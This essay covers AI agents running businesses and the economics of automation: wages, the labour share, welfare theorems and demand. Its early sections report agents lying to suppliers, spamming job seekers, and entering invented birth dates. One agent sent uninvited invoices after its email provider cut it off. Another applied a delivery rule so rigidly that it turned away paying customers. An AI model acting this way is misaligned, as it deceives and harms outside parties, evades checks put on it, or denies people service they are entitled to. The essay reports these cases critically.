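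An owner who looked only at the accounts might still choose badly. A simulated year costs $104 in computing with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, and Sol earns 93 percent as much. On those figures, the owner would probably pick Sol and end up with a model that lies.

One objection is that this is only a game. People can bluff at poker without being dishonest elsewhere, and an agent that treats simulated suppliers as opponents may treat real ones better.

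### Real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, in which a Claude model managed a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to generate profits by stocking popular products. The model often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. It gave discount codes to staff who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800 in cash and stock. Wall Street Journal reporters later persuaded a similar AI-run machine to give away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

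Models have since become more aggressive, to the detriment of people outside the experiments. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment that gave seven models $300 each, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours. Their full instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents sent 2,797 emails, and their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Most were asleep for the majority of the time, one for over 40 hours straight.

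The busy agents did more harm, and dealing with real customers did not make Grok 4.5 or Qwen 3.8 more careful. Grok 4.5 collected hundreds of job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and pestered them with offers to rewrite their CVs. One job seeker reported about three emails a day. Qwen 3.8 audited strangers' software without being asked. When its email provider cut it off, it sent out 50 invoices worth $12,350, because the payment company would email those itself. In its reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that this was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices.

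Andon Labs then tried writing down some of the missing terms for *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists the rules: no cold outreach, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and nothing a customer could get by asking a chatbot. The first two rules cover most of what went wrong at Bottleneck Labs.

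All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total before the cost of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, and Gemini 4 Neon ranked last. Astra made no sales, having calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. It applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay, including an actor who plays Santa and was available in time. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales, mostly funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but spent more on advertising than it earned.

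So the explicit rules may have helped with conduct, but they were incomplete. Where no rule applied, each model fell back on its own habits. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to do this, calling it "a false statement about identity", and Astra wouldn't even accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf. The three agents had the same goal and rules but differed in how their makers had trained them.

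### Skyfall's target

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, wants to do this with established companies. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, let its AI run most of it and double the revenue within six months. Co-founder Sam Pasupalak's broader aim is to "free humanity from all the monotonous boring operational tasks" that fill people's days, so that they can pursue creative interests (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*).

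Freeing people from boring tasks is a decent ambition, but the revenue target doesn't reflect it. Revenue could double without giving anyone more free time. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a BetaKit report that workers at an acquired company would get a "generous departure package", so they would lose their salaries along with the boring tasks. Revenue is an odd measure even of commercial success, because a shop can double its revenue by selling goods at a loss.

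By 9 November, Skyfall AI had bought three small digital businesses and put them under Steve, its network of AI agents. One had more than doubled its monthly revenue, the second's revenue was 3 percent lower than at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall says the second business had been declining for five years and has now stabilised, so a 3 percent drop may be an achievement. Results from two businesses over a couple of months are too little evidence to conclude much about how well Steve runs them.

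Skyfall handles incomplete instructions with a rule engine that checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers before Steve acts. The engine then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner might allow refunds up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. This is similar to how a sensible new employee asks when a case looks unusual, and it works as long as the engine can recognise the unusual cases. A $500 refund is easy to spot, but a friendly email that gives a supplier an invented price history costs nothing and looks routine.

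Steve also lacks some of the common sense that offices rely on. Two of its agents kept passing the same website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one didn't have the access to make the change. Two people would have sorted this out in a short conversation. Steve eventually rewrote its own procedures so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes.

### How close are agents to running a firm?

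AI agents can already do parts of the job of starting and running a profitable firm, but they can't yet do all of it by themselves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

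The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness for an automated firm, which would rely on agents to check other agents' work. Patel expected profit and loss to correct a firm that drifts away from reality, and they would, but only after customers had received the bad work.

I would not lean too hard on any of these failures, and neither should anyone planning for the next few years.

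Few human founders turn a profit within 77 hours either. Progress has also been fast. On Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.3 finished its year with $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537.

### A company with no employees

Jerry Davis, who teaches management and sociology at the University of Michigan, thinks the goal would obviously be shareholder value. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes as many paper clips as possible and eventually turns the planet into them. Davis suggests that the "algorithmic corporation" is the same thing with shareholder value in place of paper clips.

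Davis's evidence comes from existing companies. Nurses in the United States bid against each other on apps for hospital shifts, and the lowest bidder gets the work. Ride-hailing firms may pay two drivers in the same car park different amounts for the same trip. When 40 volunteers ordered identical groceries through Instacart at the same time, they saw different prices. Davis expects AI agents to go further, paying each worker the least they would accept and charging each customer the most they would pay. Davis also cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that an algorithm in control of an anonymous company could in effect own property, sign contracts and spend money on political campaigns.

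The best answer to Davis is that people run all of these companies, so human staff don't guarantee decent conduct. People designed the nursing apps, and Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, to meet the bank's sales targets. It might even be easier to ensure good conduct from software, because an owner can log every decision, test an agent on thousands of awkward cases before it meets a customer, and apply a refund rule the same way every time. Competition also helps, since a firm can hold a nurse to the lowest wage she will accept only if no other hospital offers more.

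Much of this is right, so Davis should object to the goal and the rules more than to the missing employees. The point about competition is the weakest, because Hadfield and Koh review studies, in laboratories and in real markets, in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to.

The answer also leaves out employees' ability to resist wrongdoing. A company that wants to commit a serious fraud usually needs many people to go along with it, and any of them can refuse or call a journalist. If every worker is a copy of the same model, they will tend to go along or refuse together. Whether they refuse depends largely on the company that trained the model, as it did with the birth dates. A handful of AI developers could then set the standard of conduct for thousands of firms that they don't own or manage.

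Davis doesn't think any of this is inevitable, and proposes fairly ordinary remedies. Labour law could give the status and rights of an employee to anyone who meets certain minimum standards. Antitrust and consumer law could limit personalised prices. Company law could make firms disclose their owners and directors, so that no algorithm could be a proprietor and a court would always have a person to question.

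## What would happen to jobs and wages?

Davis's company with no employees could still sell to people who earned wages elsewhere. Whether those people would keep earning wages depends on how machines affect demand for human work. Economists mostly study this with the task model, in which firms make things by completing many tasks and assign each task to a person or a machine.

### What one machine does to the demand for work

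Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo of Yale developed much of this model. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, separates three effects. Suppose one branch of a café chain uses 40 hours of staff time a day at $20 an hour, and 10 of those hours go on taking orders. If the chain installs touchscreens to take the orders, the staff lose those 10 hours. This is the displacement effect, which always lowers the labour share because money that used to go to staff now goes to whoever owns the screens.

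The productivity effect works in the other direction. If the screens cost $50 a day, the branch saves $150. If its costs were $1,500 a day, it can cut prices by a tenth, and serving the extra customers takes more work. To restore all 10 hours at this branch, the remaining 30 hours of work would have to grow to 40. The branch would have to sell a third more coffee after a 10 percent price cut, which few cafés would manage. But customers also spend what they save on other things, so much of the new work appears in other businesses.

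If the screens cost $190 a day instead, the staff lose the same 10 hours and the branch saves only $10. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like these "so-so technologies", which are bad for workers because they displace people without making anything much cheaper. Acemoglu told Fortune in June 2026 that automation raises productivity only when machines are much cheaper or better than people.

The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. The chain might start running tasting evenings, for example. New tasks raise both the labour share and the demand for workers. They have mattered a great deal over the long run, since about six in ten of the jobs people hold today did not exist in 1940. But they are not guaranteed to arrive fast enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their paper because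 displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, reinstatement weakened, and productivity growth slowed.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh doubt that new tasks would help workers against very capable AI, because a new job is usually a new mixture of old mental operations. Prompt engineering was a new job in 2023, but it consisted of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can do each of those steps, they can do the new job as soon as somebody invents it. This is a good argument, and it means that the history of new jobs is reassuring only while people remain better than machines at some of the steps.

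### The arithmetic of the average wage

One equation holds whichever theory is right, because it follows from the definitions:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is $150,000 and the labour share is 60 percent. The average wage is $90,000. If the labour share falls to 30 percent, output per worker has to double to $300,000 to keep the wage where it was. If the share falls to 6 percent, output per worker has to grow tenfold. If it falls to zero, the wage is zero no matter how much output grows.

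If the labour share approaches zero without reaching it, average wages can still rise, as long as output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks. For example, if the share halved every decade while output per worker tripled, the average wage would rise by half every decade.

The equation also leaves out anyone without a job. If the chain dismisses its ten lowest-paid baristas, the average wage of its remaining staff goes up.

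### Wages when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. Production depends on all the tasks, so even when machine output is plentiful, a shortage of people for the remaining human tasks limits the economy's output, and those people can earn high wages. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

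| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, without end | Rise for ever, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

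These results depend on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty and on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If there is a maximum, machines eventually exceed it and wages collapse, however much people save. If there are always harder tasks left, wages depend on the relative speed of automation and investment. Automation pushes wages down by moving workers into fewer and fewer tasks, while investment in new equipment pushes wages up by making each remaining worker more valuable.

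At the starting values, machines do about 61 percent of tasks. If that rose to 70 percent with no new equipment, the formula implies that the wage would fall by 17 percent. If the stock of equipment doubled at the same time, the wage would instead rise by 56 percent. With no new equipment, labor would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82 percent of tasks, because there would be too many workers for the remaining tasks. Beyond that point, a worker would earn only what a machine would earn for the same task, which is a little over a third of the starting wage on these numbers.

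In the AGI scenarios of Korinek and Suh's model, the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year. The model has one typical household that does the work and owns all the equipment, so the household gets richer even as its wage collapses. A worker who owns no equipment, such as a barista, would face the same collapse in wages without the income from equipment.

The outlook for wages could be worse or better than the table shows. If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as certain minerals, labor is no longer scarce after about 25 years, even under business as usual. If society keeps some jobs for people on principle, such as judges and priests, wages can keep growing even if machines could do everything.

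Restrepo (2025) reaches a less frightening answer about the level of wages in *We Won’t be Missed*, which assumes that every kind of work has some finite computing cost and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. If computing and energy costing $6 could do what a barista does in an hour, no café would pay a barista more than $6 an hour. But computing is useful elsewhere, so a café would still hire somebody who costs less than that. The wage therefore tends towards the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. It does not fall to zero, and the $6 might buy a good deal, because machines would be making most other things cheaply too.

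The labour share does go to zero in this model, though this could take a while. Human work is worth a fixed amount of computing, and the total amount of computing keeps growing. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the low estimate for a brain, eight billion people together have about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. At the pace since 2007, about a thousandfold in under twenty years, computers would need around thirty years to match human capacity, but data centres are now adding capacity much faster than that.

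Restrepo does not expect machines to do all the work. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, such as energy, food and logistics, perhaps alongside people. Hospitality, crafts and literature may be supplementary, so a café could keep its baristas indefinitely, but their pay could not rise above the cost of replacing them with machines.

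Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than before AGI, because some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. Korinek and Suh seem to contradict this because their model starts from different assumptions. Restrepo's workers begin with no computers and need only their own labour. Korinek and Suh's workers already depend on a lot of equipment, and full automation makes that equipment about three times as expensive to use, because its owners could use it to produce without people. A café in the zone without AI would have to pay about three times as much for its espresso machine, and the extra cost would come out of wages. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land. He adds that the combined income from labour and those resources would still rise, and that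 "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of the country as a whole, but most baristas do not own much land, so their incomes could still fall.

The more realistic reading is that wages could fall a long way even as the world got much richer. How suddenly they fell would depend on what was holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks, a group of workers can be well paid until someone finds a way to automate their last remaining task, at which point their pay drops at once.

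### Customers who want a person

These results assume that a good enough machine can always replace a person. Alex Imas thinks that customers will often want the person. The first example in Imas's 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* is Starbucks, which could have automated its coffee-making years ago. The company tried running its shops with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. It credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with making customers stay longer. Only the notes need a human, so the example is weaker than it looks, although the extra baristas do support Imas's view.

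Imas bases his main argument on the history of farm work. About 40 percent of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. Food got cheap, and because people could only eat so much, they spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites work by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changing prices about a quarter. If AI makes most goods cheap, Imas expects people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where a human is part of what the customer is paying for, as in teaching, nursing, therapy, live music and restaurants. Such work already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

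He has also run experiments on why people might pay for this. In one, people would pay about twice as much for the same item when they learned that some others, picked at random, could not have it. In another, people bid on art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent but that of a print made with AI by only 21 percent, apparently because people felt that a machine could always make another one. This is decent evidence that human work has a special scarcity value in art, but weaker evidence about nursing or coffee, where customers may care more about the result.

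Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist knew them perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. He says that enough computing could make up for whatever the machine lacked. That is probably true for customers who want to feel better, but no amount of computing can provide a person's company to customers who want that. The number of jobs that survive therefore depends largely on how many customers want human company, which surveys of people who have never used such a machine cannot show.

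Philip Trammell's objection is harder to answer. In what is evidently his reply beneath the essay, he points out that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers and the like since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet we spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept giving us new things to buy. What today's billionaires buy therefore doesn't show what everyone will buy in a much richer world, because that world will have new products, and AI would speed up their invention.

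Imas claims only that the labour share will not fall to zero. If relational work took a fifth of all spending and all of that money went to workers, the labour share would be 20 percent. By the wage equation, output per worker would then have to triple from its level at a 60 percent share to keep average pay the same. AI could well raise output that much, so the outlook for rich countries is fairly hopeful, provided enough people have money to spend. Imas is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making goods for rich ones.

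### The case for slow replacement

Acemoglu thinks full automation is too far off to plan around. In a May 2024 paper, he forecast that generative AI would automate about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut the cost of each by an average of 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, as Fast Company Middle East reported. His view had not changed much two years later, according to Digital Today. He said that AI agents were better at helping with individual tasks than at taking over whole jobs, and gave the example of an X-ray technician, who does 30 tasks.

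The method is simple enough that anyone can try other numbers. If AI automated 20 percent of tasks and saved 30 percent on each, the gain would be 6 percent, about nine times as much. The inputs describe the AI of early 2024, which has improved greatly since, so his figure of 4.6 percent of tasks now looks too low to me to use as a central estimate. The example of the X-ray technician is a better argument than the forecast, because a hospital that automates 25 of the 30 tasks still needs somebody to do the other five.

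### What the job figures show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied AI and employment using records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

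Overall, they found no sign of mass job losses. Employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. This gap has grown from 15 percent in July 2025. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap.

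Firms were mostly hiring fewer of these people rather than sacking them. Salaries hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use the Claude models to do tasks for them, rather than to help them learn or improve their own work. This fits the task model well, since only the first kind of use displaces workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books, which is most of what a new graduate offers, more easily than knowledge from experience.

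How much of the gap is due to AI is disputed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the estimated effect falls from 18 percent to 9 percent and is only weakly significant. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the comparison removes part of the real effect.

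The exposed occupations were also already on an unusual path, having done well during the pandemic and then fallen back. About 13 points of the 30-point fall from their 2020 peak only reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a reversal, because the decline continued for more than three years after the boom's gains were gone.

The most serious doubt is whether the firms in the ADP records represent the country. The government's American Community Survey shows a gap of only about 2 percent between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 percent in the ADP records. The two sources give very similar results for finance, information and professional services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The effect on young office workers is therefore probably real in some form, but it would be a mistake to apply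 the 19 percent figure to the whole economy.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at whether recent graduates could find any job. They used the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026 and compared that summer, when new graduates start looking for work, with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly, either on its own or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still had not risen significantly.

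Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead has lost something, but still counts as employed in the household survey. The payroll records show one fewer programmer. The survey also includes few people of this age, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that firms using AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms. An analysis by Yale's Budget Lab the same month found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

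None of this helps much in choosing between Acemoglu's forecast and Korinek and Suh's scenarios. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages also rise for a while before they collapse, so both sides expect a healthy job market in the early years.

### How soon?

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that the leading AI laboratories are coming to agree that AI will match people at nearly all mental work within ten years, and that some of their leaders expect this in under five. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in May 2023 that AGI could take 5 to 20 years, which would place it between 2028 and 2043. Korinek and Suh took the speeds of their two AGI scenarios from his range. Mechanize's founders expect the automation of remote work between 2040 and 2045, around the late end of that range.

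At a conference in Toronto in April 2026, Acemoglu said that widespread automation would not happen in the next few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). He was answering Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had suggested in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

Wider surveys of AI researchers give later dates, but the dates vary oddly with the wording of the question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast for machines being able to take over every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116, though the two dates ought to be close together because occupations are made up of tasks. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than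 in a survey conducted the year before. Neither date deserves much trust, and the survey predates most of the progress in AI agents.

AI may also be able to do a job without being used to do it. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by the economist Ben Jones on what limits AI even when intelligence is unlimited, including the need for physical experiments and official approval, and how quickly people change their habits.

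How fast the labour share falls affects wages, even if it ends at the same level. If it halves over 20 years, output per worker has to grow by about 3.5 percent a year to keep the average wage from falling. If it halves over five years, the required growth is about 15 percent a year, which no large economy has ever sustained.

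## Whom does a market economy serve when few people earn wages?

Wages give most households influence over what firms produce, because firms make what people with money will buy. If the labour share fell towards zero, total spending might hold up, but most of that influence would pass to the owners of machines.

### Production for consumers

Economists have had an answer to what production is for since 1776, when Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production". Smith was attacking laws that protected British manufacturers from foreign competition and raised prices for shoppers. On this view, a café exists for the people who drink the coffee, even if its owner cares only about the money.

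Buyers decide what to consume, and a café that keeps making flat whites after its customers switch to tea will lose money. The economist William Hutt popularised the term "consumer sovereignty" for this in the 1930s. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to agree on a purpose for the whole economy. If one person wants a bigger house and another wants a motorbike, firms can serve both. An economist could defend the founders of Mechanize on these grounds, arguing that they needn't explain what abundance is for because the people who receive it will decide for themselves.

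That defence applies only to people who receive some of the money. Someone with ten times as much money has ten times as much influence on what firms make, and a hungry person with no money has none.

### What the first welfare theorem guarantees

The usual argument that markets serve people well rests on the first welfare theorem, under which a competitive market leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, where nobody could gain unless somebody else lost. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) sets out the conditions. There must be a market for everything people care about, and buyers and sellers must be too small to influence prices. People must know what they want and always want a little more of something. Nobody may affect anyone else without paying for it, so a factory, for example, must pay for its smoke.

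To prove this, suppose some other arrangement would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana can't afford her new basket of goods at current prices, because otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their present one, because if it were cheaper they could buy it and spend the change on something else they wanted. So the new baskets together cost more than everything people now buy. But firms that maximise profit already produce the most valuable output they can at current prices, so the economy can't produce the new baskets.

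The proof does not cover who gets what. If ten people share 100 loaves equally, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because giving anyone an extra loaf means taking one from someone else. The same is true if one person has all 100 and the other nine starve.

Economists usually reply with the second welfare theorem, the subject of a companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026). If preferences and technology are well behaved, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own at the start and then leaving markets alone. Voters can then choose a fair distribution without giving up efficiency. This is a good answer in principle, but the most valuable thing most people own is their ability to work, which a government can't transfer and which would be worth little under full automation. Redistribution would have to move shares, land or money.

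### Ten people and ten times the output

The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive market produces the same outcome as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing. The planner gives more weight to wealthier people. An extra dollar adds less to a rich person's wellbeing than to a poor person's, but the weights exactly cancel this difference, so an extra dollar adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it.

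Economists often assume that a 10 percent rise in income adds the same amount to anybody's wellbeing. On that assumption, each person's weight equals their share of total income, and the planner maximises

weighted total = sum over everyone of (income share × logarithm of consumption)

The weights describe how the market treats people but don't justify that treatment, since they come from the distribution of income. A planner who counted everyone equally would divide output equally.

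A hypothetical economy of ten people has an output of 100. Wages are 60, which the ten share equally, and capital income is 40. One person, the owner, gets 90 percent of the capital income, and the other nine share the rest. Full automation then raises output tenfold and turns all of it into capital income.

| | Before | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 0 |
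| Capital income | 40 | 1,000 |
| Owner's income | 42 | 900 |
| Income of each of the other nine | 6.4 | 11.1 |
| Owner's weight | 42% | 90% |
| Weight of each of the other nine | 6.4% | 1.1% |

The nine are 72 percent better off, which might satisfy somebody who cared only about poverty, but together they now make up 10 percent of the market instead of 58 percent. They gain only because they own some capital. If a tenth person had owned no shares, their income would have fallen from 6 to zero, and firms would have had no reason to make anything for that person.

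The change in weights affects what firms work on. Suppose the owner has one disease, the other nine have another, and everyone would pay a tenth of their income for a cure. Before automation, the nine would pay 5.8 in total and the owner 4.2, so a laboratory with time for one project would work on the more common disease. After automation, the nine would pay 10 in total and the owner 90, so the laboratory would switch to the owner's disease.

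Abundance helps the nine buy anything that machines can make more of, but Ikeuchi points out in *Economics in the Age of AI* that even a fully automated society would have only so much land in convenient places. If everybody spends the same fraction of their income on land, each of the nine would go from occupying 6.4 percent of it to 1.1 percent. They would have 83 percent less land and 72 percent more of everything else. Under the standard formula for combining the two, they would be worse off overall if land took more than about 24 percent of their spending. Land probably takes less than that for most households, because much of what they spend on housing pays for the building, but it could easily take more in the most expensive cities.

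Ikeuchi wants a basic income partly because prices would still be a useful way to decide who gets scarce things, but only people with purchasing power can show what they want through prices.

### A welfare theorem for an economy with AGI

In the textbook version of the theorem, only people make choices. Perrier reworks it for an economy in which AI systems also choose, and sorts those systems into four kinds. A tool, like an espresso machine, does what its user and its design determine. A delegate, such as an AI that shops for its user, chooses on somebody else's behalf. An agent counts as having wellbeing of its own because it makes its own economic decisions. A welfare subject counts for a reason such as consciousness, whether or not it decides anything. When Perrier asks whether anyone could gain, humans always count, but AI systems count only if society has classed them as agents or welfare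 subjects. Perrier doesn't claim that any existing system qualifies as either.

Perrier then proves that markets remain efficient under several extra conditions, and gives three examples of how they could fail.

In one case, a household lets an AI agent do its shopping, but the agent slightly misjudges what the household wants. Perrier shows the loss is at most twice the agent's largest error. If the agent never misjudges the value of a basket by more than $5, at worst it rates a poor basket $5 too high and the best basket $5 too low, so the household loses at most $10. In another, a company sells a cheap service and also uses AI to shape what its customers want. The service might sell at a competitive price and still leave people worse off. In the last, AI produces such convincing certificates of quality that buyers can't tell genuine goods from fakes, and both sell at the same price.

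Perrier admits that economists have long known about bad agents, manipulation and hidden quality, but replies that AI could make all three common. That is reasonable, and manipulation is the most serious of the three for consumer sovereignty, because buyers have little control over the purpose of production if sellers determine what they want.

The new theorem is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. Its condition on delegates nearly requires that an agent buy what its owner would have chosen anyway. Like the old theorem, it doesn't address distribution, so the ten-person economy could pass the test as easily after automation as before. However, the theorem also assumes that no buyer influences prices, which would be hard to satisfy in that economy because the owner does 90 percent of the spending.

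### Would firms run out of customers?

The reader in 2025 worried that Google would lose a customer whenever it replaced an engineer. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a formal model of this concern, in which several identical firms sell to their own workers, among others. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages. The worker then spends less, but most of that loss falls on the firm's rivals.

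Their illustrative values, scaled to a wage of $100 a day, assume seven firms and AI that does a worker's job for $30, so each replacement saves $70. A replaced worker gets back 30 percent of the lost pay, from a new job or from benefits, and would have spent half of the rest on the firms' products. Sales therefore fall by $35, but the firm that replaced the worker bears only a seventh of that, or $5. The cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last.

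Each firm automates 65 percent of its jobs, stopping when the next job would cost $65 to convert. If the seven acted together, they would take the full $35 loss into account and stop at 35 percent. Because they act separately, workers' income falls by 45.5 percent instead of 24.5 percent, and the firms' extra profit per original job is about $1.60 a day instead of $6.10.

The result is worse when AI is expensive. If AI cost $80 a day and were easy to install, each replacement would save a firm $20 and reduce all firms' combined sales by $35. Every firm would still replace all its workers, because it would bear only $5 of the loss from each replacement, and every firm would end up $15 a day worse off per job. Promises to hold back wouldn't help, since each firm does better by breaking its promise whatever the others do. The essayist John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognised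 the argument as a modern version of "Marx's concept of coercive competition".

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income wouldn't slow the race to automate, because people would get the same payment whether or not firms automated their jobs. A tax of $30 on each automated job would slow it, because each firm would have to pay for the sales its automation cost the other six firms.

The mechanism is sound, but the model leaves out a lot of spending. In its basic form, owners buy nothing from the seven firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that adding owners' purchases helps only partly. If owners spent half their profits on the firms' products, each firm would automate about 61 percent of its jobs instead of 65, still far above the 35 percent that would suit the firms best. With AI at $80, firms would still replace everybody unless owners spent about seven-eighths of their profits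 on their products. The model also leaves out where the $80 goes. In a whole economy it is income for the company that runs the data centre and for that company's builders, suppliers and shareholders.

In the basic model, firms sell the same number of cups however many baristas they replace, and weak demand only lowers the price. Anyone who still has an income therefore gets cheaper coffee, but the totals leave out this gain because they count only money.

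In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht gives a general argument against expecting demand to collapse. He was answering a viral scenario from Citrini Research in which AI produced "Ghost GDP", output that never circulated through the economy. Albrecht replies, much as Imas does, that the money goes to the machines' owners, because every dollar of output is by definition income for somebody. Whatever the owners save pays for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into data centres.

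In one calibration for today's AI, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that extra spending by owners and by other workers makes up for 85.8 percent of the spending lost by workers whose jobs AI threatens. Even if income from AI came to a tenth of the economy, the remaining gap in spending would be less than 0.04 percent of the economy. The calculation is not a forecast, and it concerns an economy where most people still have jobs.

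Albrecht's definition doesn't quite settle the matter. Output also equalled income in the Great Depression, when both were very low. Savings support demand only if somebody borrows or invests them, and firms may not want to invest when sales are weak. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas describes the case to worry about, in which income moves from workers who would spend it to owners who already have everything they want.

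Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists also enjoy holding wealth for its own sake. If the central bank does nothing, automation leads to a slump with high unemployment, even though productivity has risen. If the central bank keeps everybody employed, automation leads to a boom. Firms invest first, and workers later consume more too, because output grows by more than enough to make up for their smaller share of it.

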